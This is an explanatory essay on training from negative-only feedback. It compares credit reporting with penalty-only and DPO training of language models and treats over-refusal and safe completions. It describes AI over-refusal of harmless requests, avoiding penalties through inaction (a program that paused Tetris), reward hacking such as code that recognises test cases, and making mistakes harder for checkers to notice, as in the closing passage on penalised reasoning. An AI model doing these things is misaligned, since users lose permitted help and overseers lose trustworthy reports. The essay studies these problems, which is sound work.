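One reason to forgive a default is that it may reflect bad luck. *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* (Garmaise and Natividad, 2017) used banking rules and currency movements to identify people in Peru whose credit ratings had fallen through no fault of their own. These people borrowed less for three years. They paid down their most troubled loans, but were still more likely to leave the credit market altogether. Among a group of seriously delinquent borrowers, the downgrade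 itself accounted for 25 to 65 percent of the later fall in borrowing, depending on when the researchers measured it.

Under negative-only reporting, such borrowers can't prove that they have recovered. A lender can see that someone's last default was five years ago, but not whether the person has since repaid ten loans or been unable to get one. Suppose 100 people have an old default. Sixty have repaid everything since and now have a default risk of 4 percent, while the other 40 have not borrowed again and have a risk of 20 percent. Their files are identical, so a lender assigns each of them the average risk of 10.4 percent. With a full-file record, the 60 people's repayments could count in their favor while the default was still on file.

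A time limit can't help the 60 without also clearing the other 40. If 900 people with clean files have an average risk of 3 percent, adding these 100 raises the average to 3.7 percent, and everyone with a clean file pays for the difference, as in Chile. A shorter limit adds riskier people to that pool and weakens the threat of a bad record. A longer limit keeps unlucky borrowers out of the market for longer and gives people who already have a default on file less reason to avoid another.

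Old records can also weaken the incentive to repay in a full-file system. Padilla and Pagano describe a model by the economist James Vercammen in which the effect of reputation fades as credit histories get longer, because once lenders are confident in their judgment of a borrower, one more payment or default barely changes it. Vercammen therefore argues that governments should stop bureaus from releasing old information, so that borrowers always have a reputation to protect.

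## What a language model learns from penalties alone

Penalty-only training makes a language model's bad answers less likely without specifying what should replace them, so the lost probability can go to any other answer, good or bad. Researchers have found that penalties alone can work almost as well as rewards, but also that they can fail completely or make good answers less likely. The outcome depends mostly on how likely the penalized answer was and how good the alternatives were.

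### Where the probability goes

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows how a penalty changes the scores that determine a model's probabilities. If the penalized output has probability *p*, its score falls in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), and the score of every other output rises in proportion to *p* times that output's own probability. A reward has the opposite effect.

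The earlier example about two medicines used the same rule without the extra factor of *p*, because it described a single penalty on a single answer. The factor reduces penalties on unlikely outputs. The same thing happens on average when a model has to produce an output before anyone can penalize it, because the model rarely produces unlikely outputs.

In a simple example, a model produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Penalizing A with a step size of 1 lowers A's score by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It raises B's score by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and C's by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. To get the new probabilities, we multiply each old one by *e* raised to the change in its score, then rescale the results to add up to one.

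| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| After a penalty on A | 50.4% | 38.3% | 11.3% |
| After a penalty on C | 61.4% | 29.8% | 8.8% |
| After a reward for A | 68.9% | 22.6% | 8.5% |
| After a reward for C | 58.5% | 30.2% | 11.3% |

Penalizing A, the model's most likely output, makes both B and C more likely. Penalizing C makes A more likely but B slightly less likely, even though B wasn't penalized. B's score rises by 0.03, but A's rises by 0.06, and an output's probability depends on its score relative to the others.

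For a small step, an unpenalized output gains probability only if its own probability is above *S* − *p*, where *S* is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities and *p* is the probability of the penalized output. Here *S* is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If A is penalized, the threshold is 0.46 − 0.60, which is negative, so both other outputs gain. If C is penalized, the threshold is 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, so only A gains.

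The most likely of the unpenalized outputs always gains, whether it is a correct answer, a different mistake or a refusal.

### Penalty-only training in mathematics

Zhu and colleagues tested penalties on two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked whether the final result was right. One version of each model learned only from penalties on its wrong answers, and another learned only from rewards for its right ones. The researchers compared these versions with models trained by PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use both signals.

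They measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in a given number of attempts, which researchers call pass@*k* for *k* attempts. A single attempt measures ordinary accuracy. With 256 attempts, a model also benefits from trying many different approaches. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a much harder competition:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
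|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

On a single attempt, training on penalties alone did about as well as the standard methods. With 256 attempts it did better, because the model kept giving varied answers. Training only on rewards made the model more accurate on the first attempt but left it unable to solve some problems it could previously solve with enough tries. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are weak evidence, and less reliable than the MATH results, because the competition has only 30 problems and the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is two of them.

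Qwen3-4B can reason at length before it answers or answer more directly, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. After training with penalties alone, it solved 94.0 percent of MATH problems on the first attempt, almost matching the 94.5 percent it achieves in its reasoning mode. Training with rewards alone brought no improvement. The researchers conclude that penalties mainly bring out abilities a model already has.

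The update rule helps explain why the penalties did so little damage. The training method penalizes every token (a word or word fragment) in a wrong answer, including ordinary grammar and any correct steps. But a token with a probability of 99 percent loses only about 0.01 from its score (0.99 × 0.01), while one at 50 percent loses 0.25. The largest changes therefore come where the model was uncertain. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes a mistake, whereas rewards keep raising the probability of answers that are already common.

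Penalties worked best overall when combined with rewards at one-tenth of their usual weight. A model trained this way solved 76.6 percent of MATH problems on the first attempt and 56.7 percent of AIME problems within 256 attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, attributed less of the improvement to wrong answers. When they trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B only on its own correct answers, its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 29.6 to 52.8. Learning from its wrong answers as well raised the score to 59.2. They calculate that correct answers produced about 80 percent of the gain and wrong answers 20 percent, but this split depends on counting the correct answers first. Zhu's results suggest that wrong answers alone could have produced much of the same gain, in which case the two signals overlap. Chen and colleagues also found that very harsh penalties lowered performance.

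### Penalties on unlikely answers

Under other conditions, penalties make a model's answers less varied. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains it in detail. It happened to B after the penalty on C. The effect gets stronger as the penalized output becomes less likely and as the model becomes more confident in its most likely output. Both trends fit the threshold *S* − *p*, because a confident model has a larger *S* and an unlikely output has a smaller *p*.

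Ren studied it in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers to the same request. Training widens the gap in probability between the answer people chose and the one they rejected. The pairs often come from an existing dataset, so the rejected answers may be ones the model would almost never write. DPO's penalty also lacks the factor of *p* that makes Zhu's penalties small for unlikely outputs. Without that factor, one penalty on C in the example would raise A from 60 to 71 percent and cut B to 26 percent and C to 3.

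More DPO training made the rejected answers less likely in Ren's models, as intended. Eventually the chosen answers became less likely too, and so did text that had never appeared in the training data. The probability had moved to the token that was already most likely at each point in the text. Ren suggests that this makes models more prone to getting stuck repeating a phrase.

Ren's analysis shows that the reward for the chosen answer cancels out the penalty's effect only where the two answers share the same preceding text. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the reward and penalty cancel at the second word, because both answers have "I" before it, but not in the rest of the answer.

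Zhu and Ren penalized different kinds of answers, so their findings are compatible. The wrong answers Zhu penalized came from the model during training, so they tended to be ones it was likely to give. Once the model stopped making a mistake, there were no new examples of it to penalize. A fixed file keeps supplying the same rejected answers after they have become rare, and each further penalty has a stronger squeezing effect than the last. A developer who trains a new model on complaints about an old one could run into this problem, since the new model may rarely make the old one's mistakes.

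The same distinction applies to rewards. In the table of three outputs, rewarding A makes the model more confident in its most likely output, while rewarding C makes the probabilities more even. The correct answers that Zhu and colleagues rewarded were often already common, so rewarding them reduced variety. Ren tested the opposite case with a tiny model with only 16 tokens. Rewarding random sequences made the model's predictions more even, but adding an equal number of penalties on other random sequences made the predictions more concentrated.

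In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that squeezing also limits models that learn from their own answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that the share of AIME problems it could solve within 128 attempts did not keep rising. They attribute this to penalties for answers that the model rarely gives. However, GRPO also rewards correct answers, and when Zhu and colleagues separated the two signals, they found that the rewards, not the penalties, reduced variety.

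As a remedy for the loss of variety, Huo and colleagues alternate GRPO with periods in which the model imitates a sample of its own earlier answers, favoring unlikely ones. A smaller Qwen model trained this way solved 63.3 percent of the problems in one competition within 128 attempts, 10 percentage points more than with GRPO alone. The remedy would help whether rewards or penalties had caused the loss, so its success doesn't show which was responsible.

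### Squeezing in chat models

Most of these experiments used mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured squeezing on ordinary conversations. It trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on two collections of paired answers, including Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies. It gives the most detail for the smallest model, Pythia-410M.

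After DPO, the natural logarithm of the probability fell by 26.4 for rejected answers, 11.9 for chosen answers, and 27.6 for unrelated answers, the largest drop of the three. In a chosen answer of 100 tokens, a fall of 11.9 would make each token about 11 percent less likely on average. The gap between chosen and rejected answers, which DPO tries to widen, grew by 14.5, so a developer who watched only the gap would have thought the training was going well.

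Mouiche and Bahi then weakened the penalty on answers that were already unlikely. In one version, the penalty has almost its full strength when the tokens of a rejected answer have an average probability of 20 percent, half its strength at 10 percent, and about 2 percent of its strength at 2 percent. With this change, the chosen answers became more likely, by 1.2 on the same logarithmic scale, and the probability of unrelated answers fell much less than before. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by only about 8.5, which suggests much of the original gap had come from pushing down answers the model was already unlikely to give.

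Ren had proposed a different fix, training the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO so that the rejected answers are no longer so unlikely when the penalties start. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model 69 percent of the time, and Claude preferred them 60 percent of the time. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, the fix reduced the damage to unrelated answers, but the chosen answers lost as much probability as they did without it. The two results don't directly conflict, because Ren's judges rated the models' own answers, while Mouiche and Bahi measured the probability of answers that other people or models had written.

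DPO also trains the model toward the chosen answers, so it is not penalty-only training, but these results show that penalties can outweigh such rewards. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that handle both images and text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO makes smaller updates in these cases, but they are often still too large.

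### Tasks the model is bad at

Penalties on a model's own mistakes can also fail, if the model has no good alternatives. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated Zhu's comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested both on mathematics and on logic puzzles, which both models found very hard. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a selection of MATH problems, and on SynLogic, a set of computer-generated puzzles:

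| | Before training | Penalties only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, logic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

In mathematics, penalties alone produced most of the gain for Qwen and a good part of the smaller gain for Llama, but they produced no gain on the puzzles. Qwen kept giving many different wrong answers to the puzzles throughout the penalty-only training, so the failure there was not simply due to a lack of variety.

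When a model is right 1.5 percent of the time, penalizing one wrong answer shifts nearly all the probability it loses to other wrong answers. Rewarding a rare correct answer makes that answer more likely, so a few such rewards can help more than hundreds of penalties. Combining rewards and penalties worked better still, so penalties were useful once rewards had steered the model toward better answers.

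Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had already seen the test questions. When given the first 40 percent of a question, Qwen completed the rest word for word for 24 percent of the problems in AMC23, another competition Zhu and colleagues used, and 8 percent of those in MATH500. Some of Zhu's gains may therefore reflect memorization. But penalties also improved first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math.

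Wu and colleagues think prior ability matters more than memory. They cite a set of logic problems about newly defined operations, which neither model appeared to have seen. Llama solved 60.4 percent of these before training. Training with penalties alone raised this to 67.2 percent, but training with both signals raised it to 76.0 percent.

### Working backwards from the failures

In theory, a complete list of failures can reveal which answers are good. Chen and colleagues note that a model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones. If we know how often the model gives each answer and everything it gets wrong, we can subtract the wrong part and keep the rest.

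Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, giving A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times, and a checker finds that only A is wrong. If the model gave only the right answers, in the same proportions as before, it would answer B 75 percent of the time and C 25 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that training on the wrong answers alone would lead to this same result, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

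Their method uses the model's accuracy on each question, which they estimate by checking every answer in a sample. A complaint inbox doesn't provide this figure. If users complain about only one bad answer in ten, subtracting the complaints removes 6 of the 60 A's. That leaves 54 A's, 30 B's and 10 C's, so A is still the most common answer.

Subtraction also works poorly when good answers are rare. If 985 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, subtracting them should leave 15, but a 2 percent error in estimating the 985 is about 20 answers. This is another way to explain why penalties were so ineffective on the logic puzzles.

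### Near misses

The update rule suggests that penalties are most useful on mistakes the model is likely to make. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found something similar using a method without penalties. They trained one copy of a model to imitate correct answers and another to imitate wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, the combined system picks the option to which the first copy assigns a much higher probability than the second does.

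On ARC, a test of school science questions, Mistral-7B answered 60 percent correctly before extra training and 66 percent after training on 6,615 correct answers. Adding a second copy trained on an equal number of wrong answers raised this to 81 percent. A few hundred examples produced most of the improvement. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added almost 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. The system worked nearly as well when the first copy had received no extra training.

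Hamdan and Yuret also varied the kind of wrong answer, and plausible ones helped most. For example, when a question asked which substance is a compound and the correct option was table salt, they tried wrong answers from the same question ("salt water"), from other science questions ("reduce the energy requirements") and from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano"). Even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to 70 percent, perhaps because imitating them cannot cause squeezing in the copy that represents good answers.

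Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already knew most of the answers but gave too much probability to plausible mistakes, since a few hundred wrong answers could hardly have taught it much science. The second copy may also have learned what wrong options tend to look like. Accuracy rose from 85 to 96 percent on HellaSwag, a test of picking the right ending for a short text. A language model had written the wrong endings, so they may have had a recognizable style. The method is also hard to use for writing text, so these results show that near misses are informative but not that penalizing them would produce gains this large.

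### Text that a model saw only under penalty

To avoid a particular piece of text, a model may have to store some information about it. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether this information could later make the text more likely. The concern was that penalizing outputs that contain leaked passwords or security flaws might teach the model what developers want it to avoid.

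Roger created 2,560 random passwords of 16 tokens each, with 26 possible tokens at each position. Roger then used DPO to train Pythia-160M, a very small model, to avoid all of them when a prompt began with "regular". The model then learned to produce 95 percent of the same passwords when the prompt began with "reverse". It never received a reward for producing the other 5 percent under either prompt.

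With the "reverse" prompt, the model nevertheless became better than chance at predicting this last group. It gave each correct token an average probability of about 4.3 percent, 13 percent higher than the chance level of about 3.8 percent. A complete password was therefore about seven times as likely as chance, though still practically impossible to guess. The effect appeared in all eight runs.

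Roger had to set up the training carefully to get this result. The effect disappeared without the two different prompts, or without freezing half of the network during part of the training. The 13 percent also comes from the point in training when the effect was largest. The result shows that a penalty doesn't always keep text out of a model's later output, but it gives little idea of how often a real system would leak something this way. Developers can reduce the risk by removing passwords and similar details from failure reports before training on them.

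### When bad labels far outnumber good ones

Many training methods need pairs of answers to the same request, but users' complaints and thanks usually concern different requests. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed KTO, a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. People typically give losses more weight than gains of the same size, by a factor of about 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. In KTO, the developer chooses how much weight to give good and bad answers.

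Let *r* be the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since training began, so that a negative *r* means it has become less likely. Let *z* be a reference point based on how far the model has changed overall. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out, KTO tries to maximize these values:

value of a good answer = λ<sub>D</sub> × σ(β(*r* − *z*))

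value of a bad answer = λ<sub>U</sub> × σ(β(*z* − *r*))

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and β controls how quickly it levels off. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> determine how much desirable and undesirable answers count, so a developer can give more weight to whichever label is rarer. *SLIME* (2026) credits these weights with letting KTO handle data in which good examples are very scarce.

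The invented assistant's users sent 150 complaints and 10 messages of praise. With equal weights, the complaints would dominate the training. If the developer sets the weight on praise, λ<sub>D</sub>, to 15 and the weight on complaints, λ<sub>U</sub>, to 1, the two groups have the same total weight.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and could still match it with up to 90 percent fewer good examples. If the data started with equal numbers of good and bad examples, a 90 percent cut would leave one good example for every ten bad ones, close to the ratio in typed user feedback. This is encouraging for developers whose records are mostly complaints, but it doesn't show that they could do without good examples.

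Changing the weights of praise and complaints also adds no information. If each message of praise counts as much as 15 complaints, each message wrongly identified as praise does too. If a user thanks a model for breaking a safety rule, the reward for that answer would be 15 times as strong as the penalty for an ordinary error. Giving praise and complaints equal total weight also doesn't reflect how often the assistant does well, since that depends on how many good and bad outcomes went unreported.

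The S-shaped curve gives KTO some protection against squeezing. When β(*r* − *z*) is −4 for a bad answer, the penalty is about one-fourteenth as strong as it was at the start. But *r* measures only how much the answer's probability has changed during training, so a bad answer that was already very unlikely at the start gets a full-strength penalty, as it would in DPO.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dealt with the imbalance in their extracted feedback by leaving the negative cases, more than 160,000 of them, out of their main training run. The training set therefore contained only successes, even though most of the feedback they had extracted was complaints.

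Squeezing could be one reason the criticized answers helped so little when the researchers added them later. Penalties are most likely to cause squeezing when they apply to answers the model in training would rarely write itself. The criticized answers may have been of this kind, since they came from many different models.

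## Refusal, inaction and concealment as ways to avoid recorded failures

AI systems can reduce their recorded failures without getting better, just as people can keep a clean negative-only credit file by never borrowing. The count falls when exposure or the reporting rate falls, as it does when the harm rate falls.

Suppose the first invented assistant's 60 monthly complaints fall to 30, and that users complain about wrong answers but not about refusals. At least three different changes could explain the fall:

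| What changed | Requests answered | Harm rate | Reporting rate | Bad answers | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 6% | 10% | 600 | 60 |
| Answers improved | 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| The assistant refused half of all requests | 5,000 | 6% | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| Mistakes became harder to notice | 10,000 | 6% | 5% | 600 | 30 |

The refusals in the third case prevented 300 bad answers and 4,700 good ones. The last case has as many bad answers as before. A team that reads only the complaints can't tell these cases apart, and neither can a training method that learns only from them.

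### Why doing nothing scores best

Suppose an assistant's answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and nothing else affects the score. The expected score is −*cp* for answering and 0 for refusing, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. This holds even if the answer would be right 999 times in 1,000, because the score doesn't include the benefit to the user.

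If a right answer earns a reward of *w*, the expected score for answering becomes *w*(1 − *p*) − *cp*. Answering then beats refusing when:

*w* > *cp* / (1 − *p*)

| Chance of a wrong answer | Smallest reward that favors answering, if a wrong answer costs 1 | The same, if a wrong answer costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.22 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 20.00 |

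When mistakes are rare and mild, a small reward for good answers is enough to make answering worthwhile. At a 5 percent chance of failure, the reward needs to be only one-nineteenth of the penalty. If the penalty for a mistake is 20 times the reward for a good answer, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent. A developer may want that limit for questions about drug doses, but scoring only failures sets the limit at zero for every question.

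Penalties alone can still favor answering if refusals are also penalized. If the penalty for refusing is *d*, answering scores higher whenever *d* is greater than *cp*. The penalty-only training in mathematics worked this way, because the program that checked the answers would have marked a refusal as wrong.

Whether a record of failures encourages refusal depends on who keeps it. Suppose users report 30 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of needless refusals, and an assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time. On 1,000 harmless questions, it would draw 15 complaints by answering them all and 200 by refusing them all. A filter for dangerous content would flag a few of the answers and none of the refusals. Both records contain only failures, but training on the users' complaints would encourage the assistant to answer, while training on the filter's flags would encourage it to refuse.

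Training may not produce the behavior that scores best in these sums. A penalty moves probability toward whatever the model was already likely to do, so a model that almost never refuses may first learn some other way to avoid the penalty.

### The program that paused Tetris

A well-known example of inaction comes from a program that plays old Nintendo games. Murphy (2013) described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, a paper for a humorous computer science conference, but the program was real. It searched a short recording of a person playing for values in the console's memory that tended to go up, such as the score or the character's position. It then played by trying many sequences of button presses in a simulator and choosing those that raised these values.

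The program was terrible at Tetris. It got a few points for each piece it placed, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

The program's objective consisted entirely of gains, so this is not a case of scoring only failures, though it could easily be mistaken for one. Murphy even assumed that winning always meant some number going up, which caused trouble in a karate game where the player has to bring the opponent's health down. The program paused Tetris because every continuation it could simulate scored worse than staying where it was. Pausing may also have raised its score. In another game, Murphy suspected that a paused screen registered as modest progress because some values, such as the position in the music, kept advancing.

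That other game was Bubble Bobble, in which the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, when its character was in danger. It tried out possible sequences of moves until it found one that led to a gain, then resumed play and quickly killed three monsters. The program had the same pause button and the same kind of objective in Tetris, but there its earlier moves had already left it with no such sequence to find.

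Rewarding success therefore prevents inaction only if the system can find a way to succeed. In the expected-value formula, the reward needed to justify acting grows without limit as the chance of failure approaches 100 percent.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot can avoid a recorded failure by politely refusing a request. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could safely have answered. For example, "How do I kill a process on my computer?" contains a violent word but only asks how to close a program.

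*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of prompts: harmful ones, clearly harmless ones, and harmless ones that look risky. Researchers measure over-refusal mainly with the third kind, but they have to test harmful prompts as well, because a model can avoid over-refusal by answering everything and can avoid giving dangerous answers by refusing everything.

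Safety training can make a model much better at resisting harmful prompts but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. One common method is to train a model to imitate refusals of harmful prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) credits a 2023 project, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, with first showing that adding such examples makes a model considerably safer without harming its general ability. In the 2026 paper's own tests of the method, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted 75 percent. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20 percent.

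The smallest model also temporarily became more likely to refuse ordinary prompts, with its probability of refusal reaching about 10 percent in the early and middle stages of training. A model at that level will still usually answer, but *Discern Truth from Falsehood* warns that a small disturbance could make it refuse.

The 20 percent figure applies to prompts that researchers chose because they look dangerous. If 1 percent of an assistant's requests were of this kind and it refused a fifth of them, it would be wrongly refusing 0.2 percent of all requests. Many users would never notice, but a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about malware might run into refusals every day. The figures also come from small models trained for an experiment, so they don't measure how often current commercial assistants over-refuse.

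### What causes over-refusal

In this kind of training, the model learns to refuse by imitation and receives no penalties, so the expected-value argument doesn't directly explain the result. But the safety examples have a gap similar to that of a negative-only record. They include only requests the model should refuse, so they don't show it when it shouldn't refuse.

Over-refusal rose after the model was trained on added refusals, which links the rise to those examples but doesn't show that there were too many of them. The problem could instead be which requests they covered or how the model generalized from them.

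*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) focuses on the wording of the harmful examples. Take the request "Write a convincing email that tricks an employee into revealing a password." If we remove the harmful part, "Write a convincing email to an employee" remains. A model that has learned to refuse the full request may also associate refusal with this harmless wording. The study calls such wording a refusal trigger and uses GPT-4o to extract triggers from training data. In the models' internal representations, the harmless prompts they refused were closer to the triggers than the harmless prompts they answered.

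This correlation doesn't by itself establish that the triggers cause the refusals. If they do, an obvious remedy is to train the model to answer harmless requests with the same wording.

Chen and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because models can over-refuse even when their training data include risky-looking prompts with helpful answers. They studied gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model. A gradient describes how training on an example would change each of the model's parameters. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also moves the model toward the answer given in the other.

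The gradients from harmful examples were similar, so their effects accumulated. The gradients from harmless prompts that looked risky were more varied and partly canceled out. The researchers also calculated the gradients that these harmless prompts would have produced if they had been wrongly paired with refusals. The harmful examples' gradients were more similar to these than to the gradients from the correct, helpful answers. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests could therefore also make it more likely to refuse harmless ones.

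Let *m* be the logarithm of the probability that the model refuses a harmless prompt, minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives the helpful answer. For a small training step of size η on a harmful example:

change in *m* ≈ η × (similarity to the refusal gradient − similarity to the helpful gradient)

Here "similarity" means the dot product of the two gradients, so it depends on their size as well as their direction. Suppose the similarities are 0.5 and 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. Each harmful example then raises *m* by 0.03. Fifty of them raise it by 1.5, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 4.5. If these are the only two possible responses, a model that used to refuse a prompt 5 percent of the time would now refuse it 19 percent of the time. Examples with helpful answers lower *m*, and the net change depends on which effect is larger.

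Chen and colleagues warn that giving harmful examples less weight might make the model less likely to refuse requests that really are dangerous. Their method, GOAL, leaves the harmful examples' gradients unchanged. It finds the few directions in which those gradients mostly point and removes those directions from the gradients of the risky-looking prompts. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompts differently, because their representations overlapped more in the model's deeper layers than in some of its middle ones.

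In their tests, GOAL improved on the next-best method by up to 14 percent in reducing over-refusal and up to 1.2 percent in safety, in relative terms. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also tries to separate the two kinds of prompts, but in an extra stage before safety training. These results suggest that developers can reduce over-refusal without removing the examples of harmful requests. They also make it unlikely that the number of negative examples alone explains over-refusal, since how the model represents similar requests matters too.

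### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI changed what it rewarded. It had trained earlier models to decide from a user's request whether to comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the earlier approach works well for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use ones, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

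In one example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem, but refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously, in one sentence. o3's response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the content of the answer.

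The newer method, safe completions, concentrates on that content. Training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance where details would be dangerous, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the next stage, the model writes its own responses, and automated graders score each one from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*). A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores:

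reward = *h* × *s*

With some invented scores for a dual-use question, we can compare this with grading on safety alone:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety, which is also the score under safety-only grading | Reward for safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

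Safety-only grading gives a bare refusal and useful guidance the same score, so training doesn't reward the model for learning to give guidance, which is harder. Multiplying the scores gives the guidance six times the refusal's score. For a harmless question, a full answer would score about 0.9 and a refusal 0.1, so refusing would no longer be the best choice.

The reward also determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a full answer has helpfulness 0.9, but graders have a probability *p* of judging it a severe violation and giving it zero. Its expected reward is 0.9 × (1 − *p*), which is higher than the reward for the guidance only if *p* is below one-third, but higher than the reward for the bare refusal as long as *p* is below eight-ninths. The model is therefore cautious mainly because it has a good alternative. The reward also can't fall below zero, so a disastrous answer scores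 the same as a useless one. A separate penalty could make the disastrous answer score lower, but if the penalty were too large, refusing would again become the safest choice.

OpenAI also revised its policy on illegal activity. Whether a model should refuse now depends on whether the response would make harmful action materially easier, rather than on whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but it should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

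Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its remaining violations were less severe, and its safe responses were more helpful. They saw similar patterns when they compared o3 with GPT-5, the first model to use the new method, although those models also differ in many other ways.

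The controlled comparison is good evidence that the reward made a difference. The improvement in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because the researchers averaged it only over responses that the grader considered safe. If the refusal-trained model answered a dual-use question in full and the grader judged the answer unsafe, that answer dropped out of the average, while the model's one-line refusals stayed in. This is a sensible way to measure how helpful a model's safe responses are, but it doesn't show how much help users got overall.

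More helpful responses don't necessarily mean fewer refusals. GPT-5 declined to give the firework details that o3 had supplied, but pointed to professional standards and offered to draft questions for the manufacturer. Compared with o3, GPT-5 would have given less help to a licensed technician and more to someone whose request was worded more suspiciously.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, so that the model still declines harmful requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This makes refusals more useful but doesn't change which requests the model refuses, so it wouldn't stop a model from refusing harmless ones.

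### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Users can at least see a refusal, but a system can also lower its recorded failures less visibly, by making them harder to detect. Suppose the system makes a mistake with probability *p*, a checker notices it with probability *q*, and the penalty for a noticed mistake is *c*. The expected penalty is *cpq*, so halving the chance of detection reduces it as much as halving the chance of a mistake.

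Google saw something like this in training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. They check it for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. For example, it might write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

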